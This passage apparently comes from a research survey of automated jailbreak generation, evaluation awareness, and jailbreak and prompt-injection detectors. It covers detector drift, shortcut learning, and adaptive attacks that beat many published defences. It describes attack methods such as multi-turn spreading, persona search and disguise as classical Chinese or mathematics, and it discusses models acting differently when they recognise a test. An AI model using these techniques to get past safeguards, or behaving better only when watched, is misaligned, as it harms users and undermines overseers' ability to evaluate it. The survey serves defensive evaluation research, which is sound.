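*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards for diversity to this kind of training. Its attacker spreads each request over several messages. An attack earns extra reward for using strategies that are rare in its group and for wording unlike that of the other attacks, but only if it is already effective enough. The table compares this attacker with two earlier trained attackers on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. All success rates allow ten tries per request.

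| Attacker | Success, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Success, Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA (rewards success only) | 97.1 | 24.4 | 0.174 |
| TROJail | 65.8 | 11.0 | 0.340 |
| CoFiBreak | 98.8 | 71.0 | 0.363 |

CoFiBreak trained only against the Llama model, so the Claude column shows how well its attacks transfer to a model not used in training. CoFiBreak did not lead in every comparison. SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini on AdvBench (26.9% to 20.0%), and TROJail was very slightly more diverse on HarmBench.

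A moderate reward for diversity reduced the success rate little or not at all. In a smaller test on 30 requests, removing either kind of diversity reward lowered the success rate on a single try. But when Song and colleagues gave diversity about twice its usual weight, success within five tries fell from 93.3% to 73.3%. When they rewarded diversity in ineffective attacks as well as effective ones, diversity rose from 0.259 to 0.321 and single-try success fell from 66.7% to 41.3%.

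Song and colleagues' most useful finding for other studies is that raw embedding similarity mostly measures an attack's topic. Embeddings of attacks with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.717. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.649, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.347. This probably explains why WildTeaming and PAIR, which used the same 159 requests, looked equally diverse by similarity even though one used twice as many tactics. Song and colleagues remove the part of the embedding that identifies the request before they measure diversity.

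*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. Its generator takes a description of an invented person, such as a pharmacist or an engineer, and writes a harmful request from that person's point of view, without a starting request. The average difference between its attacks was 0.83 in the harder of its two sets, compared with 0.67 for the most varied earlier method. But the earlier methods had to keep the requests they were given, so much of AutoRed's advantage may come from covering more topics, which is useful in a test set but isn't evidence of more techniques.

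AutoRed's harder set succeeded 81.8% of the time against GPT-4o and 43.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 74.9% and 9.7% for the best of the earlier methods. The high rates are partly a result of selection, because Diao and colleagues kept only attacks that their scoring model predicted would work on all six of the smaller models they trained it on. When asked whether the prompts might lead to unsafe answers, Llama 3 70B flagged only 16% of this set, while GPT-4o flagged 70%. Diao and colleagues interpret the low Llama figure as a sign of good disguise, but some of the prompts may be harmless.

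*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) also uses invented people. It runs six parallel searches with an existing method called TAP, each using a different persona and two strategies from a list of 12. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the attack success rate against the open model GPT-OSS 120B rose from 57.7% to 97.3%, and successful prompts per request rose from 0.72 to 2.98.

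Six searches would be more likely to succeed than one even without personas. If each search succeeded independently 57.7% of the time, at least one of six would succeed more than 99% of the time. Real searches aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others, but the right comparison for the success rate would be six runs of plain TAP. The paper's "2-6× more diverse prompts" is a count of successful prompts, which may not differ much from each other. Per query, the Llama attacker found about two and a half times as many successful prompts as before, while a smaller attacker, Granite 3.3 8B, found fewer than half as many.

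In the paper's ablation on the Llama attacker, the strategies alone raised the success rate by 34.7 points. Personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts, by 1.42 per request. So most of the gain in success rate came from a list of techniques that people already knew.

### New technique or only new wording

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a single attack technique a primitive, a combination of techniques a composite, and a composite with all its details filled in a variant. WildTeaming's second stage produces new composites and variants from primitives that people have already used. The 5,688 clusters allow about 16 million pairs, so there are many composites left to make.

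WildTeaming finds its new primitives in the mining stage. The paper lists several tactics that earlier studies hadn't documented, but these were new only to researchers, since chatbot users were already using them.

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) generated 114,000 prompts by applying 912 existing strategies to each of 125 harmful requests. This recombination added no new techniques, and no harms beyond those in the 125 requests. They call the strategies "in-the-wild", but took them from WildJailbreak, whose prompts a language model had written from mined tactics.

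A new composite should count as a new technique only if it defeats a defence that already handles its parts. The WildJailbreak results suggest that it usually doesn't. The researchers tested the trained model on new jailbreaks from the same generator, most of which were probably combinations it hadn't seen, and only 1.7% succeeded. DAN prompts, which other people had written, succeeded 14.0% of the time. For a model trained on the parts, recombining tactics apparently made little more difference than rewording them. Similarly, the malware detectors that McFadden and colleagues hardened resisted the changes they had trained on but failed against new ones.

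The evidence is confounded because the new jailbreaks also shared a writing style with the training set, and the classifier may have learned to recognize that style. A better test would remove some pairs of tactics from the training set but keep other examples of each tactic, then compare the result with removing every example of a tactic.

It is harder to say whether generators that start from a policy invent techniques. Hu and colleagues count topics, but prompts on different topics can use the same technique. Song and colleagues used a list of 397 strategies compiled by other researchers, and found that CoFiBreak's successful attacks contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many different strategies as SEMA's. This is good evidence that CoFiBreak covers known strategies better, but the count would miss any strategy not on the list, much as the toxicity study by Lal and colleagues would have missed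 a sixth type of harm. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the fixed list they used in training can't include strategies that emerge later.

### Tests that the model recognises

Generated attacks can also be unrealistic in ways that let a model recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves more carefully, the measured attack success rate will be too low.

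*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The models' AUROC, the measure Dyrmishi and colleagues used for botnet detectors, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. Jailbreak benchmarks were also recognizable as tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, a score of at least 0.90 out of 1 on every question the researchers used.

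These numbers depend on how the measurement is done. Which model had written the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and using the same questions for every model could lower AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues also note that they measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoided asking by using simple classifiers to read the internal activity of six models. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones with AUROC above 0.7 in each model.

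Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but adding or removing such remarks has little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Developers of auditing tools have started to filter for realism. Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user while another responds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if one seems implausible. With both the classifier and rewritten scenarios, the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. The classifier is meant to remove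 avoidable signs of a test, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, but keep features the test needs, such as access to secret information.

A real jailbreak is often a strange message, so removing all the strangeness from a generated one would make it less realistic. Only the clues that real attacks lack are worth removing.

Realism can also weaken a test. After Anthropic made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, some models took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they missed or ignored those opportunities. The lower rate of bad behaviour in the more realistic test was therefore not a sign of better values.

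Later work often uses the realism win rate, how often a judge model picks the audit over a real transcript as the genuine one. A perfect imitation would score 50%. A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, which raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often models cheated on their tasks. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* had the tested model criticise each of the auditor's messages before the auditor sent it. This tripled the win rate for three of four models, though it stayed below 50%. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5.

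*Measuring eval awareness* found two problems with win rates. Judges favour whichever transcript comes second, and win rates indicate more realism than the same judges' separate ratings, by 28 to 45 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge. In the study that used the tested model as critic, the same model also judged the result, so part of the gain may reflect what that particular model rates as realistic.

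That study also tested longer audits with more branches, using a similar amount of computing to the realistic audits. The most concerning branch showed more bad behaviour than the realistic audits, but even the most realistic branch looked much less like real use. The study recommends the longer audits for finding as many failures as possible in current models, and the realistic ones for models that may behave differently when they suspect a test.

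## Detectors tested on later attacks and on other collections

Developers often put a separate detector in front of a chatbot to catch jailbreaks. They train it on known attacks, observed or generated, and hope it will also recognise attacks it hasn't seen. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and tested it on the next nine. It still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the final month. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on a group of public datasets and tested them on another that was left out of training. They sometimes caught fewer than half of the attacks in that dataset.

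### A record rebuilt from votes

Piet and colleagues studied jailbreaks that add a harmful request to an "exploit", their term for a reusable text meant to get around a model's safety training. Chatbot providers keep user traffic private, so the researchers used public sources to reconstruct which exploits people used, and when, from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. Piet and colleagues took 76 exploits from 188 archived copies of the site. For each day they drew ten samples at random, favouring popular exploits. If exploit $i$ has $v_i$ net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and $\dot v_i$ is the rate at which it is gaining them, its chance of selection in each draw is

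$$p_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\max(v_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(v_j, 0)} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\max(\dot v_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\dot v_j, 0)}.$$

The term in $v_i$ represents novices, who use whatever is well known, and the term in $\dot v_i$ represents experienced users, who follow whatever is gaining attention. The researchers then attached a different harmful request to each sample, taking most of the requests from existing public collections.

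The other 900 or so jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a dated collection from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were poor, so Piet and colleagues relabelled it and discarded about two thirds of its 2,674 distinct prompts. More than half of those discarded were role-play stories written for a single purpose. The 19,650 harmless prompts are from WildChat, the log of real conversations that WildTeaming also used. Piet and colleagues had a language model respond to each one, read the 1,200 or so prompts that drew toxic responses, and found 54 more jailbreaks.

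### Retraining a detector on its own labels

The detector was a small open model from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on the first month of data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. The same kind of drift affects malware detectors, although Avast's classifiers decayed much further in about three months.

Having people label every new prompt each week would be too expensive, so Piet and colleagues used the current detector to label them. Each week they trained a new detector on everything collected so far, treating the detector's labels as correct. This cut the average false negative rate over the test period from 4.2% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with human labels on every prompt.

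Self-labelling works when attacks change gradually. The detector recognises a slightly altered exploit, trains on it, and is then better prepared for the next alteration. But if it misses a new exploit entirely, it labels the exploit harmless and trains its successor to ignore it. The method therefore depends on a good first detector, as the share of jailbreaks caught in several variations of the experiment shows:

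| Detector, labelled data at the start, and retraining interval | False positive rate | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, one month, weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3B, one week, weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3B, one week, monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama (a smaller model), one month, weekly | 1% | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
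| Llama 3B with only a new last layer trained, one month, weekly | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Human labels worked well in every row, so all of these detectors could learn the new jailbreaks. The problem was the labels they gave themselves. With one week of initial data and monthly retraining, self-labelling barely helped. It did slight harm when only the last layer was trained. Piet and colleagues repeated only the main comparison, so small differences elsewhere may be noise.

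They also tried to save computing by retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least certain about. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector then caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. Selecting uncertain files worked for Minnei and colleagues in malware detection, but they had experts label those files. A detector's own labels are presumably least reliable for the prompts it is least certain about.

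### Judging a prompt by its effect

Piet and colleagues built another detector, active monitoring, for exploits too unfamiliar for self-labelling. It tests whether a prompt can make a model misbehave, however the prompt is worded. If a chatbot's response looks harmful, a language model separates the suspected exploit from the request. The system then combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a test model. If the responses contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

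The threshold of five separates reusable exploits from two common kinds of false positive. The first is a prompt written for a single purpose, which tends to produce the same type of harm whatever request the system inserts. The second is a plain harmful request that the chatbot failed to refuse, in which case the test model will usually refuse the other requests.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 18.5% of all jailbreaks and 4.1% of those that produced a harmful response. The self-labelled detector missed only 0.2% of all jailbreaks at the same rate. But active monitoring did better than the self-labelled detector on prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods absent from the training data. Among prompts that produced harmful responses, it caught 79% of those from GCG and 51% of those from AutoDAN, while the self-labelled detector caught 14% and 10%.

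Active monitoring needs the chatbot's response, so it is better suited to finding new exploits for analysts to study than to blocking them. The prompts it finds could then go into the other detector's training data with correct labels.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a different way to warn of new attacks. The detector compares a model's internal activity on a stream of attack prompts with its activity under each known attack method, and raises an alarm only if no known method explains the stream. A version based on the stream's whole history detected 64.8% of unfamiliar sources, and one based on only the last 12 prompts detected 45.8%. Both assume that the attacker uses one method for a while before switching, so the stream from a public chatbot, which many people attack at once, would be harder to interpret. The study withheld attacks by source,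 not by date, so its results don't show how often unfamiliar methods appear.

### Why the drift may look slow

Piet and colleagues attribute the success of self-labelling to slow drift in reusable jailbreaks. Some of that slowness probably comes from how they built the data. They chose half of each day's sample according to net votes, which accumulate, so an exploit that became popular in March can still be chosen often in December, even if chatbot providers have since trained their models to resist it. Exploits from the detector's first month of training therefore keep appearing in the data, which lowers the measured drift.

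Repetition also makes retraining look good. Two of the 76 exploits had no chance of being selected, so the 3,000 samples contain only 74 distinct exploits, with about 40 samples of each on average. Once a detector has been retrained on an exploit, later samples of that exploit differ from the training samples only in the harmful request. Real users copy popular jailbreaks, so some repetition is realistic. But the overall rate of 0.3% is weak evidence of how well the detector recognises an exploit in its first week, and Piet and colleagues don't report a first-week rate.

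One of their choices may have had the opposite effect. They introduced each exploit on the day it received the most net votes, although people may have been using it for weeks by then. They also removed 18 JailbreakHub prompts because they matched a JailbreakChat exploit but had an earlier date. The benchmark may therefore introduce some exploits later, as if they were new, when a real company could have collected them in the first month.

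The exclusions probably matter more. Piet and colleagues left out machine-optimised attacks, attacks spread over several messages, and attackers who adjust to the detector, reasoning that these were rarer in 2023 and took more effort or skill. This is a defensible forecast of what a detector would mostly meet that year, but the GCG and AutoDAN results show how much a detector's error rate depends on that forecast being right. If 5% of later jailbreaks came from such methods, and the retrained detector missed 90% of those and 0.3% of the rest, its overall false negative rate would be about 4.8%, 16 times the reported figure.

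The benchmark also has only one starting month. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) finds that the results of Android malware detectors can depend on the year of their training data, and calls this "temporal luck". A detector that started in June 2023 might have decayed faster or slower.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) gives some outside support for slow change. It examined more than two million conversations and found that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages in WildChat stayed about the same over time. Its measures of complexity included vocabulary, predictability and ease of reading. This is weak evidence about techniques, because a new exploit need not be more complex than an old one.

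### Newer attacks with dates

Data for repeating the study on newer attacks are scarce. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that most security benchmarks lack the usable dates needed to study drift. Large jailbreak collections also lack them. JailbreakDB, introduced in *SoK* (2025), holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and records each prompt's source but not its date.

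The most recent dated evidence comes from a commercial product. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, began with a guardrail (a model that screens messages to and from a chatbot) that the Chinese company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June they collected threats that had got past it in live traffic. For each threat, language models expanded at least 30 examples into about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, and the team retrained the guardrail on a selection of them. The table gives F1 scores for six of the threats, in the order in which the team dealt with them:

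| Threat | March version | Just before its own update | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

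Updating the guardrail for earlier threats raised its score on a later threat by only 3 to 11 points, while the update for that threat itself raised it by 11 to 74. Close imitation of a newly observed attack was therefore very useful against that attack but gave little protection against the next one. The benefit did extend to other versions of the same technique. The final guardrail scored between 92 and 97 on three published attacks that the team had not used in training, which relied on classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical disguise.

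These scores can't be compared with the drift that Piet and colleagues measured. Ming and colleagues selected threats that the guardrail had handled badly, so the March scores don't measure its error rate on all traffic. Three of the six threats are new types of harm in ordinary wording, and at least one partly reflects what Sangfor's clients want blocked. For role-play, the March version caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones, so its main fault was false alarms. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor. The company's system normally deploys an update only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat, so high scores in the last column are unsurprising.

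### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, along with harmless emails and questions. The main detector applies logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processes a prompt, and produces a score.

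The usual way to test such a detector is to mix all the data and set some aside at random. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin instead trained the detector on every dataset but one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. (Two similar datasets counted as one here, leaving 17.)

Fomin compared the methods by ROC AUC, here out of 1 instead of 100. If each malicious prompt is paired with each harmless one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the malicious prompt gets the higher score. The results for detectors built on four language models were:

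| Language model | AUC, random split | AUC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the detector put about 88 in 1,000 pairs in the wrong order when a dataset was missing from training, up from about 4 in 1,000 with a random split. Some of the increase may come from pooling, because the 0.912 figure is based on scores from 17 separately trained detectors whose scales may differ. The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

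Accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't have this problem, also fell. On the password attacks, it was 99.5% when the detector had trained on other examples from the same dataset and 79.4% when it hadn't. It fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed set of prompts, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The detector caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although the two datasets have similar content. Results also depended on the underlying language model. On InjecAgent, a dataset of injected instructions, the detector built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of attacks and the one built on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

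Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and the paper compares the detector with other organisations' guardrails, often favourably. Zenity's interest in a favourable result is less of a concern for the main finding, which makes Fomin's own detector look worse.

AUC also covers thresholds that no company would use. Across the held-out datasets, Fomin's detector caught 55.6% of jailbreaks at a 3% false positive rate but only 20.4% at 0.4%. Setting the threshold is also difficult if the harmless prompts are unrepresentative. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a detector called MTK to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. It flagged between 12% and 27% of prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Piet and colleagues largely avoided this problem by taking their harmless prompts from real conversations.

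### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin's explanation for the high scores on random splits begins with the make-up of the data. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a detector that can identify one of these 11 datasets can label its prompts correctly without judging the requests. Always guessing the more common label in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time, based on the dataset sizes and label proportions that Fomin reports. The actual detector was right 81.8% of the time on datasets it hadn't been trained on.

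Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, using features extracted from Llama's internal activations. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

When the detector had trained on part of the Enron collection of ordinary business emails, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of other Enron emails. When Fomin left Enron out of the training data, the detector wrongly flagged 17.4%. Most of the remaining training emails contained attacks, so the detector may have learned to associate the email format with attacks.

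To look for such shortcuts, Fomin checked which features lost their value when a dataset was missing. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full detector and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention of 0.5 or less. One feature seemed to separate malicious from harmless prompts well, but it kept only 3% of its weight when one particular dataset was missing.

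Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 features changed average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data changed accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points. The 96.6% figure therefore shows only that this shortcut was available, not that a detector depended on it.

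Leaving out a dataset removes a style, but it may also remove the only examples of a type of attack, and the compilers of different datasets may disagree about what counts as malicious. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mix of harmful and harmless prompts, where recognising the source doesn't reveal the label. New types of attack or different labelling could account for some of that gap. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) withheld one type of jailbreak at a time and found nearly perfect detection of three types that had close relatives in the training data. The detector was less likely to catch more distinct strategies.

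*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guardrails on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that some guardrails had seen the published prompts in training. But the new prompts may simply be harder to detect, since about half of them present a harmful request as business or research.

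### Style in generated attack sets

Detectors trained on generated attacks are especially prone to this kind of shortcut, because one generator tends to write in one style and the harmless examples often come from another source. Suppose a developer combines 10,000 generated jailbreaks with 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. A detector that learned only the generator's style would score 100% on a random split of these data but might catch no jailbreaks written by people.

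The data from Piet and colleagues have a milder version of the problem, since almost all the harmless prompts come from WildChat and almost all the jailbreaks from elsewhere. Their detector might also have learned to spot the harmful requests they attached, which came from the same pool all year and so would not drift. But the detector missed around 90% of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts, which also contained harmful requests, so it must have relied mainly on the exploits.

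Writing harmless prompts in the same style as the attacks removes the most obvious clue for telling them apart. WildJailbreak includes harmless look-alikes of this kind, and they made a model more resistant to jailbreaks from other sources. Ming and colleagues also pair each generated threat with harmless prompts in the same form or on the same topic. Even when the style matches, some individual words still occur mostly in attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that StruQ, a defence trained against prompt injection, wrongly flagged about 70% of harmless inputs that contained such words. Another defence, SecAlign, flagged 45% to 65% of them in security contexts and under 7% in general contexts.

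Developers can check their own data with little effort by training a classifier to distinguish generated attacks from observed ones, or to identify which generator produced an attack. If the classifier succeeds, testing on a random split can't show whether the detector has learned to recognise attacks. Leaving out everything from one generator is a better test, provided that the remaining sources are different enough. Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset understates the performance gap when others were made in the same way. Two collections with different names may both contain text from the same language model, which would give a detector trained on one an unfair advantage on the other.

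## Fixed attack sets against attacks adapted to the defence

Leaving a dataset out of training tests a detector on attacks it hasn't seen, but whoever made the dataset wasn't trying to beat that detector. A real attacker may be, and can change a blocked message and try again. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested defences for language models against attackers who adapted this way. Many defences that had stopped nearly every attack in a fixed collection stopped very few of these. How much this matters in practice depends on how many real attackers adapt.

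### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). Most of the original papers reported attack success rates close to zero, measured with collections of known attacks or with general search methods that had small budgets and took no account of the defence.

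For each defence, Nasr and colleagues instead picked the kind of attacker they thought most likely to beat it. The candidates were three kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. All of them could try an attack on the defended system, see the result and revise the attack. These are the automated results for 11 of the defences:

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adapted attacks |
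|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training the model on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | above 90% |
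| Separate detector | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| Separate detector | Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, needed a different measure of success, and the attacker got past it in every case. By contrast, fixed attacks from a public benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

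The table doesn't rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attackers differed between them. The successes are solid, since Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that none had merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

On a subset of the tests, human participants succeeded in all of the scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search and none for the fixed attacks. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a scenario counted as a success if any participant solved it.

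Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. The search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and had plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues state that they were studying whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. The 95% success rate against MELON was for an attacker who had read the MELON paper and its code. But the same search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON, so feedback alone was enough to achieve most of that success rate.

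### How much of the gap comes from adaptation

Other comparisons found smaller gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) tested seven defences against prompt injection on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged over the defences, the most successful fixed attack against each one succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

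The 21.7% and the 41.8% come from different sets of cases, though. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take much more computing, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 were easier to attack than the rest, some of the 20-point rise is due to the choice of cases. The success rate of the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much.

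The 41.8% may also be too low. MELON and MetaSecAlign let through at most 50% of adaptive attacks in this study, compared with 95% and 96% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The target models differed, and the effort put into the attacks probably did too. An adaptive success rate reflects only what one search found within its budget, so a more capable attacker might do better.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, show how much the choice of attacker can matter. They put a guard model in front of Vicuna 7B, an old and weakly defended chatbot. The guard cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 74% to 3%. A second adaptive attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Testing with only the first attack would have missed that the guarded system was vulnerable to an attack that succeeded about six times as often.

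Newer models show the same pattern. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tests another guard, Llama Guard 3, in front of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On HarmBench, the guard cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%, and that of ready-made jailbreaks from 25.6% to 8.2%. It barely affected one of the two adaptive attacks, which succeeded 98.0% of the time without the guard and 97.9% with it. The other attack's success rate fell from 50.0% to 39.9%.

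Results also differ between fixed sets. The same guard reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak's prompts only from 31.4% to 29.3%, so part of what looks like a failure to handle adapted attacks may be a general failure to handle disguised requests.

The fixed sets so rarely succeeded against two other models in the study, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, that Le and colleagues left both models out of that comparison. Adaptive attacks on them succeeded 16% to 30% of the time when no defence was added. A developer who used only the fixed sets could not have told whether a new defence made these models safer.

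### Too few strategies in the training examples

He and colleagues give two reasons why defences against prompt injection fail. The first is that the defences judge whether text looks like a known injection, when they should judge whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. An attacker can change how the text looks and keep the same goal.

The second reason is that developers who train a model to resist injection usually build the synthetic training attacks from a handful of templates, and the model learns to resist those. An adaptive generator doesn't necessarily fix this, because it may keep repeating one successful strategy, as jailbreak generators rewarded only for success tend to do.

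The paper's own defence, RETA, tries to address both problems. Its attack generator earns extra reward for strategies not found among earlier successful attacks, and the agent learns to check each action against what the user asked for. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time against RETA, and the average success rates on the two models were 2.9% and 3.8%.

These results are good, but they reflect two changes, so they don't by themselves show how much the varied training attacks contributed. He and colleagues also chose the attacks used to test their own defence. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their designers' tests, although those tests were mostly weaker than this one.

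### A search directed by the defence

A generator rewarded only for variety produces attacks that differ from known ones in arbitrary ways, and the defence may catch all of them. An adaptive search keeps the changes that bring an attack closer to getting through, so the attacks it finds depend on which defence it is run against.

One of the safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity. It separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the adapted prompts, because the search had moved their scores into the range of harmless prompts. A varied but undirected set of attacks might have contained a few prompts in that range by luck.

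Attacks adapted to a defence do not have to use a new technique. Nasr and colleagues deliberately relied on existing ideas, and against the defences that add instructions to the prompt, the successful attacks were the same types that worked with no defence. A measure of novelty based on technique would give such attacks a low score. A measure of diversity could also give a high score to a set of attacks that all fail.

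An attack is therefore adaptive only in relation to the defence it was developed against. If researchers save the successful attacks and try them on the next defence, they have a fixed set again. Many of today's fixed sets began in roughly this way, as prompts that worked on an earlier model when they were published. This is presumably why Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to make resistance to the particular attacks in their paper the goal.

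Defences can also adapt. Le and colleagues propose a system that records a lesson after each successful attack and adds the relevant lessons to the agent's instructions on later tasks. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 98.0% to 17.8% and that of a second from 50.0% to 7.8%. The advantage was smaller on GLM-5.2, where the system cut the second attack's success rate from 15.6% to 8.5% and the best existing defence cut it to 10.1%. The attackers had a fixed number of queries for each request, so the results don't show what would happen if they continued after the defence could no longer learn.

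### Refusal and robustness in three Claude models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful. The success rates in percent were:

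| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations, such as encoding the text | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals (PAIR) | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
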